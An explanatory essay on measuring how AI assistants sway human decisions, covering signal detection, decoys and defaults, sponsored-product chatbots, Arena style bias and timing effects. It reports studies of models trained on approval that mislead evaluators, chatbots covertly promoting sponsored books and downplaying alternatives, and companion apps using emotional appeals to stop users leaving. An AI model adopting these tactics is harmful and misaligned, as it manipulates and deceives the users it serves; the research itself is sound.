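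This result partly reflects the choice of questions. Jones and colleagues wanted questions that people often get wrong, and average accuracy in a trial run was 47%. Across their four experiments, true claims had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their answers. So d′ describes how a group responds to a particular set of questions, and a low value does not mean the group is gullible in general.

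### Why greater leniency does not prove manipulation

When approvals of good and bad contracts rise together and discernment stays the same, whatever influenced the managers probably had little to do with any particular contract's quality. Pressure, flattery and a late hour could all have this effect, so a pure shift in leniency is a reason to suspect manipulation.

But honest information can have the same effect, because the best threshold depends on how common good contracts are and how much each kind of mistake costs. In signal detection theory, a manager should approve a contract when the impression it makes is at least β times as likely to come from a good contract as from a bad one, where

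β = [P(bad) / P(good)] × [(V_R + C_A) / (V_A + C_R)].

V_R is the value of refusing a bad contract, and C_A is the cost of approving one. V_A is the value of approving a good contract, and C_R is the cost of refusing one. The threshold corresponding to β is c = ln(β) / d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies this reasoning to people who check AI work, treating over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

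For the managers whose state changed, d′ was 1.06 and c was −0.51. That threshold would be optimal if both kinds of mistake mattered equally and about 63% of contracts were good. If the assistant had truthfully told the managers that the purchasing department had already rejected the worst bids, they could reasonably have become just as lenient without being manipulated.

People can also be too strict. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements about deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people's first judgement, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of only 0.43 and a strict c of 0.63. People were right in about 52% of the disagreements, but would have been right in roughly 62% if they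 had always adopted the AI's advice. An assistant that made these people more willing to adopt its advice, even by flattering them, would have improved their decisions.

A good track record is another sound reason for leniency. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students an assistant that was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and told them the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of students, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. The students were right to take the record into account, but doing so left them vulnerable to being misled. When the reliable assistant argued for a false answer, it succeeded 96% of the time.

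Without feedback, students could not adjust in this way. They followed a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. Varying an assistant's record can therefore help test why people are lenient towards it. If they are no more lenient towards a reliable assistant than an unreliable one, their trust does not come from evidence of its accuracy.

It also helps to know which options the leniency applies to. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a general tendency to judge claims true from "myside bias", a tendency to accept claims that match one's own views. Similarly, managers using an AI assistant might approve anything on a Friday evening, including contracts the assistant advises against. Attachment to the assistant might instead make them lenient only towards the contracts it recommends.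 Calculating c separately for recommended and other contracts would distinguish these two cases.

Unchanged leniency does not rule out manipulation either. Suppose an assistant gives managers so much irrelevant detail that they approve 60% of good contracts and 40% of bad ones. Total approvals are the same as at baseline and c is still 0, but d′ has fallen from 1.05 to 0.51.

### Approval and correctness after training

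Training on approval can reward a model for being persuasive rather than right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported such a case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After training on human feedback, a model that nobody had told to mislead anyone won more approval from human evaluators, although its answers were correct hardly more often than before. The evaluators also approved more of its wrong answers.

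In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined Wen and colleagues' code and found serious faults in the experiment's set-up. In the question-answering task, the model usually saw too little of the text to work out the answer, and the reward model saw none of it, so training could hardly reward correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the task with the full text and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not use human evaluators, so people might still have become more likely to approve the remaining wrong answers. They accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. But the original experiment is now poor evidence of how often ordinary training makes models mislead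 people.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that satisfaction and misleading language rose together. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating. In a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked, including unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements). These figures don't measure how well people judged the answers. Researchers would need approval rates for both correct and incorrect answers, before and after training, to find out whether such training makes people more lenient or less discerning.

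### How much worse an option can be

Leniency and discernment are hard to translate into practical terms. A company would probably rather know how bad a contract the assistant could get past its managers. The *quality equivalent* answers this by expressing a tactic's effect as an amount of quality. It comes from a logistic model of consent,

log-odds of approval = a + b × quality + t × tactic,

where the tactic is 1 if the assistant uses it and 0 if it doesn't. The tactic adds t to the log-odds, and lowering quality by t/b takes the same amount away. An option that is t/b worse is therefore approved just as often with the tactic as the better option is without it.

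Suppose a contract's quality is judged by its price, and each 1% increase in price lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.10. If the Friday message raises the log-odds by 0.60, its quality equivalent is 0.60/0.10, or a 6% higher price. On a £200,000 contract, that is £12,000. If 60% of managers approve the contract at the usual price without the message, about 73% approve it at that price with the message, and 60% approve it with the message at a 6% higher price.

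In the earlier example, the change of state moved the threshold by 0.51 on the z scale, about half the gap of 1.05 between good and bad contracts. A contract midway between good and bad would then win approval about as often as a good one did before the change.

Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues made this kind of comparison with real customers in *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010). A South African lender sent loan offers to 53,194 former clients, and the researchers randomised the interest rate and eight features of the letter, such as whether it included a photograph. Each cut of one percentage point in the monthly interest rate raised the application rate, which averaged 8.5%, by 0.3 percentage points. A photograph of an attractive woman raised demand by about as much as a cut of two percentage points, roughly a quarter of the interest rate.

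The photograph did not change the loan, though some clients may have taken it as a hint about the staff or the branch. Bertrand and colleagues could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the clients had all borrowed from the lender before. They also found that features meant to trigger a quick, intuitive response had a clear combined effect on demand, while those meant to prompt deliberation did not. They call this evidence suggestive, because how the features should be grouped is debatable. They also had only modest success predicting which features would matter.

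A weak tactic can have a large quality equivalent. The photograph's persuasion rate was below 1%, yet its effect matched that of a large cut in interest, partly because clients responded so little to the interest rate. Cutting the rate by a quarter would have brought in only about 0.6 more applications per 100 letters. If people ignored quality altogether, b would be zero and even the weakest tactic would have an infinite quality equivalent.

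Dividing by b also makes the result imprecise. If the researcher's 95% confidence interval for the effect of price runs from 0.04 to 0.16, the Friday message could be worth anything from about 4% to 15% of the price, even if the researcher knows the effect of the message exactly.

The simple model also treats the tactic and quality as separate influences, but a tactic may make people less sensitive to quality. Suppose that on Friday evenings each 1% increase in price lowers the log-odds by only 0.05, because tired managers skim the figures. A researcher who tested the message only at the usual price would still find an effect of 0.60 and report a quality equivalent of 6%, but the contract could be 12% more expensive before approval fell back to 60%. The researcher would have to test the Friday message at higher prices too to find this.

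## Framing of comparisons

A *frame* is a feature of how someone presents a choice, such as the order or wording of the options, that can affect what people choose without affecting what they get. In the Friday version, the worse contract frames the one that the assistant is trying to get approved. When an assistant finds, lists and describes the suppliers, it also chooses the frame.

### A decoy in the supplier contract

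Suppose the manager has to choose between supplier A, which is more punctual, and supplier B, which is cheaper. The assistant adds one of two further offers:

| Offer | Price over two years | Deliveries on time |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | £220,000 | 98% |
| Supplier B | £200,000 | 92% |
| Decoy that favours A | £230,000 | 96% |
| Decoy that favours B | £210,000 | 90% |

The decoy that favours A is worse than A on both price and punctuality, but compared with B it is worse only on price and is more punctual. The other decoy favours B in the same way. A researcher randomly assigns each manager one of the decoys. Nobody chooses a decoy, but 70% of managers choose A when the decoy favours A and only 40% when it favours B.

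Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this *attraction effect* in 1982. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) distinguishes it from the *compromise effect*, in which a new option makes an existing one look like the middle option. A third supplier that charged £260,000 and was on time 99.5% of the time would make supplier A the compromise.

Fixed preferences cannot explain the attraction effect. If every manager had a fixed ranking of all the offers, adding a decoy could only take choices away from A and B, since anyone who ranked B above A would still do so. If 55% chose A without a decoy, adding one could leave A's share at 55% or lower it, but could not raise it to 70%.

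The managers might still have learned something from the decoy. Someone who knows little about packaging could infer from the £230,000 offer that £220,000 is a fair price for punctual delivery. To rule this out, the researcher could show all the managers both decoys as examples of market prices beforehand and then vary only which one appears in the final choice.

### Defaults, order, anchors and wording

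A *default* is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. People may keep it because changing it takes effort, or because they assume whoever set it was recommending it. Only the second involves a reason to think the option is good.

Defaults also influence decisions made in conversation. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave 1,648 people classic decision problems through a chatbot. In three of the problems, which concerned a budget, an investment and a job offer, the chatbot either presented the options neutrally or described one of them as the existing arrangement. Participants tended to stay with the existing arrangement. Before the decision, some participants answered easy questions, such as ones about their taste in music, while others had to keep track of several musicians whose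 fees and ratings depended on one another. The harder conversation strengthened some of the effects but not all.

Another of their problems, about travelling by car or public transport, is harder to interpret because only one version mentioned sustainability. Someone who cares about the environment could treat that as a relevant fact, so a difference in responses between the versions would not necessarily be a framing effect.

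The order of the options can also change how well a default works, according to field experiments cited in *Which Way to Nudge* (Goldin, 2016). A researcher who tests only one order may therefore misjudge the default's effect.

An *anchor* is a number that pulls people's estimates towards it. The estate agents who followed altered asking prices could have been treating those prices as evidence. That cannot explain an experiment described by Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence and gave longer sentences after higher rolls. If an assistant mentions that some packaging contracts cost £300,000, a manager may likewise find £220,000 more reasonable, whether or not those contracts are comparable.

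The best-known evidence on gain and loss wording comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble that had a one-third chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it. When the same result was described as 400 people dying, only 22% did. Some participants may have understood "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two descriptions not quite equivalent for them. The surgeon's survival figures also present one result in two ways, but they leave less room for misreading.

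### Choice with frames

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. That inference breaks down when the same person would choose A in one frame and B in another. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, extend the theory by making a choice depend on two things:

c(menu, f).

"(A, f): Choice with Frames" separates the menu A, which is the set of alternatives, from the frame f, which it defines as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but still affects the choice. A default or the order of the alternatives is part of f. A decoy is strictly part of the menu, although a researcher can treat it as a frame if nobody would want it.

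Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, ask what we can conclude about a person's welfare when framing changes their choices. Roughly, they say that someone unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available. The rule therefore ranks A above B for a manager who would choose A with either decoy, and it never overrules a consistent choice like this one. But it gives no ranking for managers whose choice would change with the decoy, and these are the people whom framing affects. The rule is also hard to apply, because most managers decide on a contract only once, so we see them in only one frame.

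### What 40% and 70% reveal

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn something about a group even if each person chooses only once. Their method rests on four assumptions:

1. The frame does not change which option a person really prefers. The season would fail this test in a choice between hot chocolate and ice cream.
2. Which frame people see is unrelated to how they would choose. Random assignment ensures this.
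3. Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
4. Nobody defies the frame by choosing A only when the frame favours B, and B only when it favours A.

Let Y₀ be the share who choose A when the frame is against it, and Y₁ the share who choose A when the frame favours it. In the decoy example, these are 40% and 70%. The 40% chose A despite a decoy that favoured B, so they would have chosen A in either frame. By the same reasoning, the 30% who chose B despite a decoy that favoured A would always have chosen B. Together these *consistent* choosers make up 70% of managers, and the share of them who prefer A is

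Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁) = 40 / (40 + 30) = 57%.

The frame moves the remaining 30%. This is the flip rate again, with the decoy in place of the AI's recommendation.

The experiment does not show what those 30% prefer. All of them might prefer A, or none of them, so the share of all managers who prefer A could be anything from 40% to 70%. The 57% applies to everyone only if those 30% resemble the other managers, and they may not. Suppose managers resist a frame only when they have a lot to lose. If late deliveries would shut down some factories, the managers of those factories would insist on A whatever the decoy, and A would be overrepresented among the consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck found a difference of this kind in workplace pensions. The employees whom the default moved were more likely than the others to prefer joining the scheme, which was the option the default favoured.

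One remedy is to compare consistent and inconsistent people who have similar recorded characteristics, such as education. Another is to make some participants more susceptible to the frame without changing what they prefer. Goldin and Reck suggest having them memorise a ten-digit number first. Suppose the 40% and 70% came from managers who had to do this, and that the figures are 48% and 68% among managers who did not. Without the memory task, 48% always choose A and 32% always choose B, so 80% are consistent instead of 70%. The share who always choose A is 8 points higher than with the task, and the share who always choose B is 2 points higher. Four in five of the people whom the task made susceptible therefore prefer A, provided that the task never makes anyone more consistent. The preferences of the 20% whom the decoy moves even without the task remain unknown.

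The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake in every frame. For example, if managers don't read the clause on B's exit fee, they could choose B consistently and regret it, and changing the decoy would not expose the error.

Defiance can make the 57% estimate far too low. Suppose 30 managers in 100 dislike being steered and always choose against the decoy, 60 follow it, and 10 always choose A. The experiment would still produce 40% and 70%, but all the consistent managers would prefer A, not 57% of them. Without the fourth assumption, 57% is only a minimum for the share of consistent managers who prefer A, and the share of all managers who prefer A could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. This much defiance is unlikely with a decoy that few people notice, but it is more plausible with an assistant that people suspect of selling something.

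### When an AI selects and describes the options

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular ebook readers picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Some used a search page and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were on average no better or worse than the others.

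A reader who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. If m is the share of readers who would take whatever the system promotes, the share who choose a sponsored book is m + 0.2(1 − m). Solving for m gives the last column, on the assumption that nobody avoids a book because of the promotion:

| What readers saw | Chose a sponsored book | Estimated share moved |
|---|---|---|
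| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 3% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 9% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 52% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 44% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 26% |

Listing a book first had little effect compared with what the chatbot wrote about the books. The chatbot praised the sponsored books and gave the alternatives short, flat descriptions. Caveats were also 55 percentage points more common for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones. Caveats can be useful advice, but sponsorship was random, so differences in the books themselves do not explain the gap. An assistant that can make real alternatives look worse has less need to add a decoy.

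Salvi and colleagues found that such caveats were the strongest predictor of choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the alternatives. But they did not assign these tactics at random. The chatbot adapted to each reader, and it may have written more caveats for readers who were already easy to persuade. To isolate the effect of playing down the alternatives, a researcher would have to keep the sponsored book's description fixed and randomise the descriptions of the others.

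The weak effect of order fits a small comparison in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), where 30 people each made 50 choices between two products. The order changed their choices by 4 points, which was not statistically significant, while a persuasive nudge changed them by 9.9 points. However, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) notes that position bias in search results is well documented. Perhaps order matters more in long lists, where people never reach the later options, than when there are only two or five options.

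The order of a list can also influence people indirectly, when an AI reads the list for them. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shopping agents chose the first of two products in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else separated the products. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that a hotel's place in a list of five had almost no effect on most models' recommendations, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. A traveller who sees only the recommendation cannot correct for this effect.

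An assistant can also frame a choice through the questions it asks. If it asks a manager how much late deliveries cost but never mentions the budget, a punctual but expensive supplier will probably look better. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated this with 40 shopping tasks. When the assistant asked neutral questions, a model acting on the answers chose the sponsored product in 40% of the tasks. When the assistant chose questions that suited the sponsor, this rose to 70%, and the shopper was worse off in 12 tasks and better off in none. Because the shoppers were also simulated, the result shows that selective questions can steer a choice but doesn't measure how much they would steer people.

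Users can sometimes frame a comparison themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested instructions that a user could add to a request, such as asking for a comparison table. The most effective instruction cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models. The tests did not measure what people chose after seeing the recommendations.

### People who compare two AI answers

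Comparisons also decide how AI models rank. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the formula that reward models use. A model can therefore score higher with longer or better formatted answers, even if their content is no better.

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the calculation. For length alone, the adjusted formula is

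P(A over B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz),

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

The β terms are the models' scores, and γ measures how much voters favour length. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes answers three times as long, so that z is 0.5. If γ were 1, the wordier model would win 62% of the votes. Its score would be 0.5 higher under the ordinary formula, but the two scores would be equal under the adjusted one, because the length term would account for the whole advantage. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists.

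The adjustment changed the rankings noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first. Length mattered much more than any kind of formatting.

Length is only partly a frame, because a longer answer may explain more, and a user who wanted an explanation has good reason to prefer it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be better in ways their data do not record, so adjusting for length could remove some real quality along with the padding. They planned randomised trials to address this. A trial could show voters the same content at two lengths, although it is hard to shorten an answer without losing content.

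Tone raises the same difficulty. When Arena extended the adjustment to emoji and tone in 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them, so the tone was part of what they wanted.

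An answer's position on the screen is a clearer case, because nobody has a reason to prefer the left. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena now corrects for both. But the advantage for models from the same developer may be partly deserved. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* had found that Google's Gemini models did better when they continued a conversation begun by another Gemini model.

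Style adjustment has since spread, but not to every ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for style and for how long an answer takes to load. Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of search assistants for style in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models with reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. Unless the training corrects for style, these reward models will probably also learn the voters' preference for long answers.

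### If no frame is neutral

A critic could object that all these measurements lack a baseline. Every list has an order, for example. If every choice is framed in some way, it seems arbitrary to say the decoy moved managers towards A, when the other decoy could equally have been moving them towards B.

Some decisions may have a privileged frame. *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty* (Leland, Schneider and Wilcox) defines "transparent" presentations of choices that involve risk or delay, and shows that each such choice has only one. Researchers could use that presentation as a principled baseline for, say, a choice between two investments. The result does not establish how an assistant should describe two suppliers, or which book it should mention first.

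In general, though, the measurement does not need a neutral frame. A researcher can assign several frames at random and report the range of choices, here 40% to 70% for supplier A. Goldin and Reck's calculation does not require either decoy to be the normal one. The researcher can also use the range to measure the effect of an assistant's choice of frame. If the assistant picked a decoy at random, 55% of managers would choose A on average. Always picking the decoy that favours A raises this to 70%, an increase of 15 percentage points.

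The 55% is a reference point for the assistant's behaviour, not an estimate of what managers want. Goldin and Reck note that switching evenly between two frames pulls the result towards 50%, because the people who follow the frame split evenly. Among the consistent managers, 57% prefer A. A two-point gap rarely matters, but it could decide a referendum that needs a supermajority.

The range also depends on which frames the researcher tries, and adding a frame can widen it but not narrow it. Researchers could make the range artificially wide by including frames that no assistant would use, or artificially narrow by leaving out effective ones. They should choose the frames in advance, preferably from what real assistants produce. If A's share then stays between 68% and 71%, the assistant has little influence through those frames, and it hardly matters which of them is neutral.

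## Timing and emotion

A decoy changes what the manager sees beside the contract, and the Friday version also changes when the manager sees it and probably how they feel at the time. Timing and emotion are harder to vary in isolation than a list of suppliers, because so much else changes with them.

### Randomising the moment

To apply a same-option design to timing, a researcher randomly assigns managers to receive the request at 9:30 on Tuesday or 5:50 on Friday. Suppose each group has 200 managers, and 62% of the Tuesday group and 72% of the Friday group approve. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference is about 1 to 19 points.

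Those 10 points are the difference between groups defined by when the assistant sent the request, and some managers may have decided later. If 30% of the Friday group left the message until Monday, the researcher should still count them in the Friday group. Managers who answer on a Friday evening may be unusually conscientious, or they may approve anything, so leaving out the others would undo the random assignment. If managers treat a request they open on Monday as they would a Tuesday one, all of the difference comes from the 70% who decided on Friday, and the effect on them was 10/0.7, or about 14 points.

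Researchers should test the effect of decision time in a separate experiment, preferably with both good and bad contracts. Suppose managers who have twenty minutes approve 70% of good contracts and 30% of bad ones, while managers who have two minutes approve 66% and 48%. If half the contracts are good, the overall approval rate rises only from 50% to 57%, but the managers' ability to tell good contracts from bad (d′) falls from 1.05 to 0.46. An experiment with only good contracts would have shown just that time pressure made managers slightly stricter.

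A deadline gives people information and also puts pressure on them. To separate these effects, a researcher could tell all participants that the offer expires tonight but give only half of them a short time to answer.

Managers who can't tell whether a deadline is real should approve equally often when real and invented deadlines are worded the same way, even though waiting loses them the offer only if the deadline is real. To learn whether managers treat deadlines as evidence, the researcher has to give them a way to check, such as a dated quote from the supplier. Managers who hurry only when the quote confirms the deadline are using the deadline as information. If they hurry just as much when the quote contradicts it, pressure is the more likely explanation, though managers with good reason to trust the assistant might not check the quote.

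### Hungry judges and the order of cases

Without random assignment, researchers can easily mistake some other difference between cases for an effect of timing. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges in Israel, whose working day included two food breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easiest answer, which was to refuse.

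Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied later that year that the order of the cases was not random. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. If a session began with prisoners who had lawyers and ended with those who did not, favourable rulings would fall from 35% to 15% even if the judges never tired. The fall in the data was larger, and Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

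In 2016, Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will mostly hear short ones then, and short cases are more often refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce a sizeable fall in favourable rulings without any fatigue. Hunger or tiredness may still have played some part, but the original figures almost certainly overstate it.

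An assistant's records have the same weakness. If it sends routine renewals on Friday afternoons and difficult new contracts on Tuesday mornings, managers will approve more on Fridays however alert they are. The dispute also shows why a researcher shouldn't assume that tired people become agreeable. The easy answer for a judge was to keep the prisoner in prison, whereas for a manager with an approval button on the screen it is probably to approve.

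### Judgement that moves without any influence

People also change their answers when nobody has tried to influence them. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six ideas generated by AI and one written by humans. The human idea was the same in both rounds, and participants did not know it would return.

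The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01 (p = 0.121), so there may have been no general rise. The evidence that individual ratings are unsteady is stronger. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the change was more than noise. Neither the time of day nor the number of days between rounds significantly predicted the ratings, but 63 people is a small sample for finding such effects.

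This matters for any experiment that asks people before and after an influence. Suppose 60% of managers approve a contract in principle on Tuesday, and 75% approve it after Friday's message. If a group that received no message goes from 60% to 66% over the same days, the message accounts for only 9 of the 15 points. In general,

effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where T₁ and T₂ are the first and second results in the group that received the message, and C₁ and C₂ are those in the untreated group.

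The untreated group has to answer twice because the first question can affect the second answer. Managers who have already given an opinion may want to be consistent, or may have spent the week thinking about the exit fee. An untreated group that answered only once would not be subject to these effects.

An untreated group matters even more if the assistant approaches only the managers who refused. In Ponce's survey, about 12% of people changed their answer within minutes. If 40 managers refuse and 12% of them would change their answer regardless of what the assistant writes, about 5 will approve the second request.

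Zhang and colleagues show how such a correction can change a conclusion. After the first round, they tuned an AI system to the researchers' ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first round's. When they subtracted each person's change in rating for the human idea that person rated in both rounds, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the gain disappeared, but the interval still includes a gain of 0.29. Their correction also assumes that ratings of human and AI ideas drift equally, which is uncertain because the human ideas came from published papers and scored much higher in the first round. Having a separate group rate unselected AI ideas in both rounds would have avoided that assumption.

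### An appeal at the moment of leaving

An AI system in conversation can also time its messages according to what the person says. Companion apps, which offer chatbots marketed as friends or partners, can detect when some users are about to leave, because those users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations across three chatbot datasets. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half.

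They then tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then said it was leaving. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) contained an emotional appeal, most often a suggestion that the user was leaving too soon. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none, and including it lowers the overall share to 31%. Real users with months of history may get different replies from those sent to a simulated user after a short chat.

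To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 participants chat with it for 15 minutes. Participants then had to send a goodbye, and the software randomly chose one of six replies. After that, participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
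|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving early | 43 | 0.98 |
| Plea not to leave, because it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |

All five appeals kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell. The ratios are large because almost nobody wrote anything after a neutral farewell; the most effective appeal added about 80 seconds. The hint also practically requires a reply, since people can only hear the "one more thing" by asking. Two of the researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each appeal. In 75% of these the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. So some of the extra use came from people trying to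 leave without being rude.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. It did not depend on a long acquaintance, at least on this scale. (Attachment that builds up over months is a separate matter.)

The experiments don't test whether the goodbye itself made people easier to influence, because every participant received the reply at the same point and only its content varied. To test this, a researcher would have to send the same hint halfway through the chat to some participants and at the goodbye to others. The participants may also have been less determined to leave than someone who needs to be elsewhere, because they left when the software told them to and were being paid for their time.

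De Freitas and colleagues held the option fixed in one respect, since everyone could keep talking to the same chatbot. But they set no standard for whether staying was good for the participant, so the extra minutes measure influence, not harm. The pretended grab of the arm gives no reason to stay. Unlike the other appeals, the hint makes a claim about the option, that there is something worth hearing. Someone who stays to hear it is responding to information, even if the information turns out to be empty.

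Complaints would be a poor guide to which appeals work. When 1,137 other people read one of the exchanges, the pretended grab raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale. With the hint, the score was 43, not significantly different from the score with a neutral reply, although readers rated the hint as more manipulative. Recognising the tactic may offer some protection, however. In a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reports that curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they perceived an intention to manipulate them.

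### Feelings about the option and feelings from elsewhere

Psychologists distinguish *integral* emotions, which come from the option itself, from *incidental* ones, which come from something irrelevant to it. For a manager considering a contract, worry about relying on a single warehouse is integral, while gloom from a film they saw last night is incidental, since they would have been just as gloomy about any other contract.

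Only incidental emotion gives a clean test of a state effect. A researcher can randomly assign managers to watch a sad film or a dull one and then show them all the same contract. Neither film contains anything about suppliers, so if approvals differ between the groups, nothing the managers learned from the films justifies the difference.

It is nearly or entirely impossible to change integral emotion without also changing the information people have about the decision. To make managers more afraid of the single warehouse, the researcher has to change the warehouse or its description. A vivid account of a fire at another supplier's depot raises fear, but it also reminds managers of the risk of fire. If approvals fall, the fear, the reminder or both could be the cause. Giving everyone the same statistics on fires beforehand would only partly separate the two effects.

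An incidental-emotion experiment can cleanly establish that mood affects approvals when it shouldn't, but it covers few of the things an AI system is likely to do. An assistant that seeks approval has little reason to show users films. In the farewell experiments, the feelings all came from the exchange itself, either curiosity about what the chatbot had to say or anger at being told to stay. Estimating how much a particular assistant gains from its users' emotions requires the messier comparisons.

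### Checking that the state changed

If the sad film has no effect on approvals, sadness may not influence them, or the film may not have made participants sad. Experimenters therefore include a *manipulation check*, which measures whether the treatment produced the intended state. "Manipulation" here means the experimental treatment, not manipulative influence.

Researchers can ask managers how they feel, but asking either before or after the decision can bias the results. If managers rate their mood before deciding, the question may make them notice the film's effect and correct for it. If they rate it afterwards, the decision may affect their rating. To avoid both problems, researchers can show the film to a separate, randomly drawn group and ask only about their mood. To detect fatigue or hurry, they can also record behaviour, such as how long managers spent on each page or whether they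 opened the appendix.

A good check also measures states that should not have changed. In the experiment with short and long chats, De Freitas and colleagues asked about curiosity and enjoyment. People who received the hint rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 after a neutral farewell, while enjoyment was between 56 and 58 in every group. So people probably did not stay because the hint made the chat more fun. But participants gave the ratings after the conversation, so those who had stayed may have inferred that they had been curious.

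Even a successful check does not show that curiosity caused the extra messages, because nobody assigned curiosity at random.

Researchers also sometimes check that the AI followed their instructions. This is useful, but an assistant can follow an instruction to frighten people and still not frighten anyone.

### Hidden aims in financial and emotional decisions

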